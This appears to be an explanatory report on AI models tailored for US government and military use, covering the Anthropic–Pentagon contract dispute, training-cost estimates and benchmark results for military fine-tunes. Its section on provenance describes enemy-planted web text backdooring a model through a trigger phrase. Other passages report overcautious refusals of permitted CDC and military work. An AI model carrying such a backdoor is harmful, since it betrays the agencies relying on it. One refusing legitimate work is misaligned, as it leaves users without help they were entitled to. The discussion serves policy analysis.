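Suppose an official pastes in a year of phone-location records and asks for a profile of every American who attended certain protests. With the commercial Claude, the model might decline, a safeguard might block the request, or Anthropic might notice it and act against the account. Claude Gov might also decline. If it complies, the monitor may record a high score, but nothing interrupts the work. The request probably breaches the contract, but Anthropic has no direct way of finding out. Of the three layers, only the model's own training can stop a request once someone has typed it, and outsiders know least about that layer.

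### What the government terms allow

Anthropic began making exceptions for governments before Claude Gov existed. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of possible military action. Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* now includes a general clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate.

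These public descriptions understate how much the Pentagon's terms allowed. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example. The California court found that by January 2026 the terms also permitted offensive cyber operations (attacks on an adversary's computer systems) and "certain intelligence collection". Collection goes further than analysis because it involves obtaining new information about people, not just studying what an agency already holds. The court did not specify which kinds of collection the terms covered.

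According to the complaint, the public policy forbids exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons, and surveilling people without their consent. A military hacker who asks Claude Gov to help break into a foreign network may be acting within the contract, while a commercial customer who asks for the same help violates the public policy. Anthropic describes the government terms, an addendum to the public policy, only through examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban on designing weapons still applies.

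The Pentagon's version always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the court treated this as undisputed. The complaint describes such warfare as "without human oversight", so the ban presumably does not cover weapons that a person supervises.

Anthropic gave different reasons for barring autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude, including Claude Gov, was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that the company had never trained or tested it to do so. It objected to mass surveillance partly because the law predates AI that can analyse personal information on such a scale. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Better models could resolve the concern about reliability, but they would not close the gap in the law.

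Neither restriction prevented the Pentagon from adopting the product. While both were in force, its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In its appeal brief, Anthropic also says that Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two bars. Michael recalled in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them "in real time" whenever it wanted an exception. The Pentagon saw this as a veto over operations. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving them,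 and Lin found no evidence that it had asked for any restriction beyond the usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon's worry is understandable, because a commander in the middle of an operation would not want to wait for a supplier's response.

The argument was about the contract, not how Claude Gov behaved. At a hearing on 30 July 2026, the government's lawyer said the department had "never asked" Anthropic for a special model and simply wanted to use the product without the company's limits, according to Parloff's live report, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it built Claude Gov on direct feedback from government customers. Both could be true if the feedback came mainly from intelligence agencies, or if customers complained about refusals and Anthropic decided on its own to build a separate set of models.

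### The refusals at the CDC

The clearest example of why an agency might want a tailored model comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin's order does not describe those prompts, but they were probably questions about dangerous pathogens. Such questions are routine at the CDC, but AI companies treat them with suspicion when they come from the public.

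Anthropic said it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". The change could have been a new system prompt, a looser classifier or a different model. In an email to the Pentagon, sent in December 2025 or later, the company still described the problem as only "almost resolved".

The Department of War cited the episode against Anthropic. According to Parloff, the government's lawyer said at the July hearing that a guardrail had interfered when the CDC tried to do something permitted. The department feared the same thing would happen where the safety of troops or civilians was at stake. Lin replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions. In her order, she added that nothing in the record suggested the CDC blamed the problem on malice or negligence, or disliked Anthropic's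 fix.

Lin's reply is persuasive but incomplete. The CDC ran into refusals that Anthropic had designed for the general public, and Claude Gov exists to avoid that kind of problem, so the episode supports tailored models more than it counts against Anthropic. But the government's worry has some merit even for Claude Gov, because a model that refuses less may still refuse at a bad moment. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work. These tests can find many unwanted refusals, but they can't cover every request someone will make in a crisis.

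## Are these models fine-tuned or trained from scratch?

Every national security model whose origin is public was adapted from an existing model, and no lab or agency appears to have announced one trained from scratch. Anthropic has described Claude Gov in court as "fine-tuned". The OpenAI and Google chatbots on GenAI.mil have the same version numbers as commercial releases. OpenAI and xAI's offers of "custom models" are vague enough to include training from scratch, but pretraining a frontier model would cost roughly the maximum value of either company's Pentagon contract.

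### Five ways to make a different model

A lab that wants different weights can start from several points in the training process. Starting later costs less and produces a model more like the public one.

The latest stage of training from which a lab can start is the finished assistant, which already has its conversational style and refusals. To fine-tune it for the analyst with the Secret cable, the lab would collect a few thousand cables, pair each with a good summary, and adjust the weights until the model tends to produce similar summaries. Adding examples in which the model answers questions it used to decline would reduce its refusals. This takes little computing power, but the lab needs people who can write good examples, and for classified work they may need clearances. The model keeps nearly all of the public assistant's knowledge. The main danger is side effects. Training the model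 to stop refusing classified documents may also weaken refusals that the lab wanted to keep.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer contains a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin grids, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000, which hold 320,000 numbers in total. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized grid of corrections to add to the original. The lab can store the addition separately and remove it later.

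The lab can also go back to the copy it saved before post-training and post-train it differently. The public and government models would then share their knowledge but learn separately how to behave, so the public assistant's refusals would carry over only if the lab taught them again. This takes far more work than fine-tuning a finished assistant, because the lab has to repeat the safety training, the tool-use training and all the other training that makes the model useful.

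Continued pretraining adds knowledge to an existing model. The lab resumes training the model to predict the next token, this time on specialist text such as years of intelligence reports or a large collection of writing in a particular dialect. It normally mixes in general text as well, because a model trained only on new material gets worse at what it learned before. The lab then has to post-train the model, because training on raw documents makes the model behave less like an assistant. The resulting model keeps most of the original's general knowledge.

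In distillation, a large "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student". The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and training adjusts the student's weights so that its predictions come closer to those probabilities. Alternatively, the student learns from text that the teacher has generated. An agency might want a distilled model if it has to run on a small server at a remote base. The student may begin with random weights, so a supplier could truthfully call it trained from scratch even though it learned mostly from an existing model. It may also inherit the teacher's errors and refusals.

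Finally, the lab can pretrain a new model from random weights on trillions of tokens. The lab would probably reuse its code, its methods and much of its data, so a government model pretrained by OpenAI could still resemble the public ChatGPT.

### What the computing would cost

A standard rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the weights used.

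Frontier labs don't publish these numbers, so the table uses an invented model with 500 billion active parameters, pretrained on 40 trillion tokens. The costs assume chips rented at $2 an hour each that perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in a well-run training job.

| Method | Tokens | Operations | Share of full pretraining | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
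| Fine-tuning | 2 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | One 20,000th | About $8,000 |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% | About $4 million |
| Distillation into a model a tenth of the size | 5 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | About 5% | About $9 million |
| Pretraining from random weights | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 100% | About $170 million |

The distillation figure includes both training the student, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and running the teacher on the same 5 trillion tokens, which takes another 5 × 10²⁴ even though the teacher's weights don't change.

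The table omits separate post-training because the formula fits it badly. Much modern post-training has the model attempt a task many times and rewards the successful attempts, so the cost depends on how long the attempts are and how many the lab discards.

The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts are capped at $200 million each. The chips for the pretraining run would cost about 85% of that at $2 an hour, and $250 million at $3 an hour. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed experiments, and the largest current runs may be bigger than this example. The contracts also have to pay for other work.

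The comparison makes a government-only frontier model unlikely under these contracts but doesn't rule one out. A lab could build one with its own money and hope to earn it back from later sales, but it would then have a strong reason to sell the model to everyone else too, in which case it would no longer be government-only.

The cost argument also applies only to large models. Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes just under 10²³ operations, or about $130,000 of chip time on the same assumptions. A defence contractor could easily afford that for a narrow task. But such a model would be far less capable than Claude or ChatGPT, so it's implausible that the products carrying those names were made this way.

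### What "fine-tuned" establishes about Claude Gov

The clearest statement about any frontier lab's national security model is in Anthropic's complaint of March 2026. Anthropic lists "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" among Claude's defence uses. Claude Gov is the only known product that fits this description, although Anthropic later describes the Claude Gov models as "specialized" and "tailored" without repeating "fine-tuned".

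Anthropic's earlier descriptions were less precise. When it launched the models in June 2025, it called them "a custom set", and its head of public sector told the press they were "custom-built", as Nextgov/FCW reported. Either phrase could describe fine-tuned models or models pretrained for the government.

The complaint is stronger evidence than a press release because lawyers sign complaints and can face penalties for knowingly false statements of fact. Anthropic also had nothing to gain in this case by claiming that it had fine-tuned a model it had really trained from scratch. The phrase "version of Claude" also suggests fine-tuning.

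The phrase is less clear about which kind of adaptation Anthropic used. A lawyer could reasonably apply "fine-tuned" to a finished assistant with some extra training, a separately post-trained sibling, or even a model that had gone through continued pretraining. Anthropic's claims about the product don't settle which it was. Ordinary fine-tuning could produce fewer refusals. Better command of "languages and dialects" might need only a modest amount of extra text if Claude already knew them fairly well, but would probably require continued pretraining if Claude barely knew them.

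The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software and that "a new model must be trained to completely replace the old model". This finding seems at first to contradict the account above, because a reader could take it to mean that Anthropic pretrains every Claude Gov model from scratch.

The finding concerns whether Anthropic can change a model after delivery, not how the model was trained. Emil Michael had warned in a Pentagon memo that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. Anthropic replied that a delivered model is static. A software company can fix an installed program with a patch that rewrites a few lines of code, but a language model's behaviour is spread across billions of weights, and no engineer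 can confidently find and edit by hand the few that cause a particular refusal. The lab instead trains its own copy further and delivers the result, which the customer installs in place of the old model.

In this sense, even a small amount of fine-tuning creates a "new model". If the K2 Team fine-tuned all the weights of its largest K2-Horizon model on a single cable, many of the weights would change very slightly, and the team would have another 758-gigabyte file to deliver. With LoRA, it could send only a small set of added weights, so "completely replace" probably describes how Anthropic delivers its models rather than a technical necessity.

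It would also be absurd to read the finding as a statement about pretraining, because Anthropic would then have to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each time it wanted to correct one unwanted refusal.

### What OpenAI's words leave open

ChatGPT Mil, the military's chatbot, seems to follow OpenAI's commercial releases, one or two versions behind. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that it ran a model called 5.4 Terra and that staff would soon be able to use GPT-5.6 Terra, "OpenAI's latest frontier model". Civilian agencies had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise that month. The source is anonymous, and OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model without renaming it, but a model pretrained for the Pentagon probably wouldn't have a commercial model's version number.

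The same source said that staff could use ChatGPT Mil to generate "reliable models for repeatable workflows", such as filling in travel forms. Staff would not pretrain a model for this, so the source presumably meant custom GPTs, which leave the weights unchanged. If someone close to the project calls these "models", then describing models as "custom" elsewhere is weak evidence about their weights.

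The "custom models" that OpenAI offered in June 2025 could come from any of the five methods, or involve no training at all. The first contract's purpose was to "identify and prototype" uses of frontier AI in the Pentagon's administration, which describes finding work for existing models. The disputed contract draft that The Intercept obtained refers to the "refinement" of OpenAI Mission Models, which also suggests that the company already had a model to refine.

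OpenAI says that it is deploying its own models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories for scientific research and national security work. These laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and they have some of the government's most powerful computers and many staff with high clearances. If any part of the government were ready to pretrain its own large model, they would be obvious candidates. They could still have a secret project to do so, but they evidently find a commercial supplier's models useful.

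### What is known about Google and xAI

There is strong evidence that Google did not pretrain a separate model for government. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reports that the Pentagon added "Gemini for Government 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash" to its portal in April. These version numbers match Google's public series, as expected if the government version is the public model in a different environment.

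Under its classified agreement of the same month, Google is supplying access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. According to The Next Web, the deal does not involve "custom model development or bespoke military applications". But the government may ask Google to adjust its safety settings and content filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

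Google could probably meet many such requests without any training. Neither report describes what Google has agreed to do if the Pentagon objects to a refusal trained into Gemini itself.

Much less is known about xAI. The reporter, Vincent, describes Grok for Government as "an xAI Grok frontier model that's tailored for federal use", but the description is Vincent's own, and neither xAI nor SpaceX answered questions about it. It at least identifies the product as a Grok model. xAI has not defined the separate "custom models for national security" it advertised in July 2025, and may not have delivered any.

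Officials tend to discuss all these products as ordinary commercial ones. In September 2026, Michael said that users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, preferred "the newer versions" of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. The summary line of Vincent's article on those remarks mentions "military-tuned frontier AI models", but the text refers to "commercial frontier models", and nobody quoted in it describes any tuning.

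In March 2026, as the Pentagon prepared to drop Anthropic, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the department was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments" and that "engineering work has begun on these LLMs". He did not say that the Pentagon was building its own model. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, which quotes him, names OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the models under consideration. By that account, the government owns the computers, and the engineering could consist largely of installing and securing another company's model.

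The Pentagon's plans for training on classified data, reported in March, also start from existing models. According to The Decoder, a lab would bring a copy of one into a secure data centre.

### Should a government build its own?

Several people have proposed that the US government own more of its AI, although the best-known proposals are not for a secret military model. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for publicly owned and operated layers of the AI industry, arguing that they would serve national security better than dependence on a few leading companies. In 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein suggested a "public option", a government-developed model that people could use instead of a private company's. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of AI companies.

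The military's own efforts are more modest. In March 2026 the Army announced Project Aria, which is meant to develop and deploy AI models and tools for soldiers' specific problems. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes the project alongside startups with similar aims. One of them, Smack Technologies, calls itself a "frontier lab for national security" and says it trains its AI on combat-relevant data. It had just raised $32 million, all of which would cover about a fifth of the chip rental for the example pretraining run. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, told Defense One that such companies "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". He said they mostly adapt open models for classified use, and that secure fine-tuning is one of their main services.

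The best argument for training from scratch is provenance, or knowing where a model came from and what went into it. An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model inherits its pretraining. If an enemy had planted documents on the web that trained the model to behave strangely in response to a certain phrase, the agency might never discover this, and fine-tuning might not remove it. Michael complained in his memo that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He was criticizing Anthropic, but the government has since conceded, as the court noted, that Anthropic's technology is in itself no riskier than any other black-box model. The concern therefore applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

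Secrecy is a second reason to train a model from scratch. An adversary can open an account with a commercial chatbot, practise deceiving it for months, and then try the most successful tricks on the military version. A model unrelated to any public one would give attackers less to practise on. Building it inside classified facilities would also keep its design away from companies that may be poor at catching spies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that Silicon Valley lacks the counterespionage background that competition with China requires.

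Owning a model would give the government control over changes to it and over its continued supply. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who now works for the AI company webAI, told Defense One that defence organisations want "sovereignty: control over the model, the data, and the infrastructure it runs on". A state that owned its model would not have to negotiate a usage policy with the supplier or worry that the supplier might withdraw. But a government can get some of this control by buying rights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the Pentagon needs military AI that can be modified and upgraded later, and argues that the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring the necessary intellectual property has become "conflicted". A better contract might solve that problem for much less than a new model would cost.

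The main argument against a state-built model is that it would soon fall behind. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian predicts that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". Officials would have to compete with the world's richest companies for scarce engineers and chips, and legislators would fight over where to put the data centres. He also expects political interference in what the model learns, for instance in how much weight one newspaper gets over another.

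Nighohossian mainly criticizes a public service that would compete with ChatGPT, so some of his objections are weaker against a military model. An intelligence agency doesn't need to win customers, and it might accept an inferior model in exchange for knowing its origins. Speed is still a problem. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complains that papers like the Vanderbilt proposal are often six months out of date, which hardly matters in government but is a very long time in AI. The Pentagon took about six months to launch ChatGPT Mil after work began, even though OpenAI had already built the model.

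The limited supply of text also weakens the argument from provenance. If a two-page cable is about 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning job in the table would use the equivalent of 2 million cables, and full pretraining would use 40 billion. No agency is likely to have enough suitable secret text for pretraining, so a state-built frontier model would have to learn mostly from the same web pages, books and code as the commercial ones. Nobody could read 40 trillion tokens to check for planted material. It would be a real improvement for the government to know which documents it had used, but it still wouldn't know everything the model had learned from them.

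On balance, a large government model pretrained from scratch would be a poor purchase unless the government came to distrust every commercial supplier or lost access to them all. Pretraining makes more sense for small models with narrow tasks, since an agency could afford it and might be able to inspect much of the data.

### A verdict on each product

The verdicts below cover only whether the supplier pretrained the model specially for government. "No" means the supplier has identified the public model it used. The other verdicts are judgements based on the evidence above and are, from most to least confident, "almost certainly not", "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

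| Product | Pretrained for government? | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Microsoft's isolated cloud | No | The existing GPT-4 |
| Defense Llama | No | Llama 3, fine-tuned by Scale AI |
| ChatGPT Gov | No | The public GPT-4o |
| Claude Gov | Almost certainly not | A pretrained Claude, given extra or separate training |
| ChatGPT Mil | Almost certainly not | Commercial GPT releases, perhaps adjusted |
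| Gemini for Government | Almost certainly not | Commercial Gemini releases, perhaps adjusted |
| Grok for Government | Very unlikely | An existing Grok model, perhaps adjusted |
| OpenAI's models for vetted cyber defenders | Very unlikely | Existing OpenAI models with fewer guardrails |
| OpenAI's custom models, including any Mission Models | Unlikely | An existing OpenAI model, adapted by an unknown method |
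| xAI's custom models | Unlikely | Unknown, if any exist |

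## Does tailoring make a model more capable?

Tailoring can make a model much more useful to a military customer, mostly by getting it to answer questions it used to refuse and by teaching it specialist facts and vocabulary. There is little evidence that tailoring makes a model reason better. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published test scores for its national security models, and no independent scores seem to exist. The closest evidence comes from smaller models fine-tuned and tested by the US Army, a start-up and a group of Korean researchers.

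The analyst's Secret cable shows why these gains are different. The public model might refuse to summarize the cable even though it could do the job well, misread the abbreviations and the dialect, or understand every word and still not notice that the source's dates contradict each other. Fine-tuning can readily fix the refusal and can help with the vocabulary. Spotting the contradiction depends much more on what the model learned in pretraining. Of the four improvements Anthropic claims for Claude Gov, one concerns refusals and the others seem to be mainly about knowledge.

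### Answering what it used to refuse

A model may refuse a question it could answer, so a drop in refusals can look like a large gain in ability. EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that makes models for military laptops and other local devices, has tried to measure how often models refuse. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. The company asked US Army veterans to write realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The veterans wrote them without AI help, and the main author of the questions had spent 20 years in the Special Forces.

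A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model classified the response as a refusal, an evasion or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
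| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet also returned a blank response to 12.8% of the questions, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them.

These figures don't show how often soldiers meet refusals in ordinary work, because the veterans picked questions that were likely to cause them. EdgeRunner AI also sells an alternative to the models it criticizes. Refusals were rare in a gentler test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave 21 general models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics rules. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, and most scored above 90%. But the team had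 screened out violent content, and picking the correct rule from a list is easier for a model than helping to plan an operation. Even so, words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger a few refusals. Most of the paperwork on GenAI.mil is probably closer to this test than to the veterans' questions.

EdgeRunner AI made EdgeRunner 20B by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. The training barely changed the refusal rate (see the last rows of the refusal table). Teaching a model about military matters evidently doesn't make it more willing to discuss them, so Claude Gov's lower refusal rate is unlikely to come from training on defence documents. Anthropic probably had to work on refusals separately.

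### Learning new facts and vocabulary

Fine-tuning is a rather poor way to teach a model facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on how models store and recall facts, summarizes earlier research that found models learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning and may start to invent others. Some of the apparent learning may just be better retrieval of what the model absorbed in pretraining. A model can also learn a fact in only one direction. If it is trained on "Operation X is the evacuation of the embassy", it may be unable to name the operation when asked what the evacuation was called.

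*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found that models trained on many different rephrasings of a small body of text learned more of it and forgot less of what they had learned before.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared the main ways of giving a model new information. They wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which had happened after the training of their three small models ended. Each question required the model to combine several facts and had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. These are the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B:

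| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6% |
| Continued pretraining on descriptions of the events | 32.0% |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the events | 81.3% |

The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning on questions and answers, because the team generated the training and test questions from the same descriptions and the model had therefore practised on very similar material. The experiment may also understate how well continued pretraining works, because the team used LoRA on a small part of each model instead of retraining all the weights. Still, the gap between 32% and 65% is a strong argument for retrieval when an agency only wants a model that can answer questions about its files.

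Tailoring is more promising for teaching a model vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a series of models that the US Army Futures Command fine-tuned on computers at the Naval Postgraduate School. Ruiz and Sell asked TRACLM and Zephyr, a general assistant built from the same base model, how to keep an advancing armoured brigade supplied with "Class III and Class V". Zephyr's answer treated these as consumables and repair parts, while TRACLM's correctly identified them as fuel and ammunition. Ruiz and Sell chose the example to show off their model, but a commander who relied on Zephyr's answer would have ordered the wrong supplies.

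### How three military models scored

Besides TRACLM, two later projects give enough detail to judge. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports how the start-up's model performed on military questions. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes Salute-LLM, which researchers at two Korean universities built with the defence company Hanwha Systems.

| | TRACLM-v3 | EdgeRunner 20B | Salute-LLM |
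|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
| Military training data | About 500,000 questions and answers from Army publications | 1.6 million records | 107 million tokens of US doctrine and government documents, plus 255,000 questions and answers |
| Main military test | 577 questions from Army courses | 5,768 questions in four sets | 973 multiple-choice questions |
| Score | 69.9% | Against GPT-5: 3 wins, 2 losses, 7 ties | 86.0%, up from 72.0% |
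| Best general model in the comparison | Llama 3 8B: 72.9% | GPT-5 | GPT-5: 92.2% |

TRACLM-v3 scored nine points higher on the Army questions than Mistral's own assistant, which has the same base model, so the military training probably helped. But Llama 3 8B, a general model of about the same size, scored higher than both. TRACLM-v3 had a clear lead on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows another in an Army text, where it scored 85.6% and Llama scored 59.5%.

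The EdgeRunner result is weaker than it sounds, because a "tie" only means that the difference was not statistically significant. It sounds the most impressive because EdgeRunner 20B can run on a laptop and GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world at the time. The 12 comparisons come from four sets of questions at three reasoning settings, and some of the sets were small. On the 142 cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and this counted as a tie.

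The choice of test questions may also have helped EdgeRunner 20B. The company used the same question-writing software for its training data and for three of the four test sets, although it changed the instructions, removed overlapping questions and had Army officers check the tests. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, on cyber operations, from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B did not win any comparison on it. The main results leave out gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military questions, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning added.

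*SALUTE* is more informative because Park and colleagues tested the model after each stage of training. Continued pretraining on doctrine raised the multiple-choice score from 72.0% to 78.5%. Fine-tuning on questions and answers brought it to 85.1%. A final stage, which trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, added about one point. Without continued pretraining, fine-tuning brought the score to only 80.3%, about five points lower than with it.

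Salute-LLM also beat an untuned Qwen model with nearly four times as many weights, but lost to GPT-5, which had no special military training and was over a year old when the study appeared. GPT-5 had an advantage because the researchers used it to filter the test, and this filtering would have tended to keep the questions whose official answers matched GPT-5's own.

The three projects show that training on military material can help a small model catch up with a larger one. A frontier model would probably gain less from the same material, because it has already learned most of it. GPT-5, for example, scores 92% on published doctrine, which leaves little room for improvement. If Claude Gov has much more knowledge than the public Claude, the extra knowledge presumably comes from material that is rare or absent in ordinary pretraining, such as text in uncommon dialects.

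### Reasoning better

Labs improve models' reasoning after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more capable. It used a tiny model pretrained on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps, so the researchers knew exactly what problems the model had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning made the model's first attempt more reliable but did not increase the share it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. When the reinforcement learning used problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the pretraining range, the model solved more of these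 longer problems. It also solved some problems of 15 to 20 steps, a length at which it had previously solved almost none.

Pretraining also limited where the model could apply its skills. The team set the same kinds of problem in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to that context if it had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, even in very simple problems, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less. This suggests that a lab cannot add a completely unfamiliar kind of reasoning at the end of training, though the model had only 100 million weights and Claude may behave differently.

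*Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends using mid-training to supply missing basic skills and reinforcement learning to combine and strengthen them. For a national security model, this would mean going back to an earlier stage of training, which could take hundreds of times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning.

None of the three military projects did this. EdgeRunner AI tried adding worked reasoning from a larger OpenAI model to its training data, but the results got worse. FitzGerald and colleagues say their aim was to inject knowledge, and they suspect that simple questions and answers suited that aim best.

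Good scores on military questions are also weak evidence of good military judgement. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on 136 tactical scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the laws of war, while small models designed for portable devices broke them at rates approaching 70%. EdgeRunner 20B might do better than those small models, but its ties with GPT-5 on written questions don't show that it would.

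General models are improving at intelligence work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that some can now do tasks that used to require scarce, highly trained experts. One class of Anthropic's models was much better than another at working out where a photograph was taken, which the company attributes to better knowledge of the world and better vision. The tests were partly artificial, but an agency that keeps fine-tuning last year's model could miss a gain like this.

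### Forgetting and delay

Training a model on new material can make it worse at things it already does well. Salute-LLM and its base model were both scored on five general tests covering knowledge, science, mathematics and common misconceptions. The average score fell from 64.0 to 61.1 after the fine-tuning on questions and answers, then recovered to 63.4 after the last stage. The team had mixed many general examples into the training to limit the damage. On a separate test of following precise instructions, Salute-LLM scored 71.0%, against 76.3% for Qwen's own assistant of the same size.

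EdgeRunner 20B lost even less. It did significantly worse than its base model in only one of 18 comparisons, on school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting, where it made about 29% more errors. But achieving this took over 40 full training runs. In two runs that differed only in the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, the higher rate produced more than four times as many errors on infantry questions. So forgetting seems manageable for a careful team, at least as far as these tests can detect it.

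Delay may be a bigger drawback, because when a lab releases a new general model, it has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, and the customer has to approve the result. The fine-tuning itself can be quick. TRACLM-v3 trained for 26 hours on four chips, and the whole process, including writing the questions, took about three days. A frontier model would take longer, but the training data can be reused.

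Approval is much slower. ChatGPT Mil took from February to August 2026, although in June an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in early July, Nextgov/FCW reported. By August, civilian agencies had a newer OpenAI model than the one ChatGPT Mil reportedly ran. There is no evidence that OpenAI had retrained the model, so the delay probably came from preparing and securing the system. Later updates should be faster now that the system exists, but a version with altered weights would also need its own tests.

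An old base model can also limit a specialized one in ways that fine-tuning doesn't fix. TRACLM-v3 could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words, because that was its base model's limit. Ruiz and Sell acknowledged that this ruled out summarizing long transcripts.

### Is a newer general model with good documents better?

An agency could avoid much of this trouble by giving the latest general model a good library of documents to search. Scale AI, which once promoted a fine-tuned Llama, now advertises military agents "powered by whichever model comes next". A general model with such a library is probably the better choice for most questions about doctrine, procedures and recent reports. GPT-5 beat Salute-LLM and Llama 3 beat TRACLM-v3 on the main tests, even though neither project describes giving the general models documents to consult. Access to documents would probably have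 widened the gap. Replacing an outdated manual in a library is also much easier than removing its contents from a trained model.

None of these studies tested an older military model against a newer general one with retrieval on the same questions. The closest evidence is from Yang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models beat the same models with retrieval by 13 to 16 points. But those models were all the same age, and the fine-tuned ones had been trained on similar questions.

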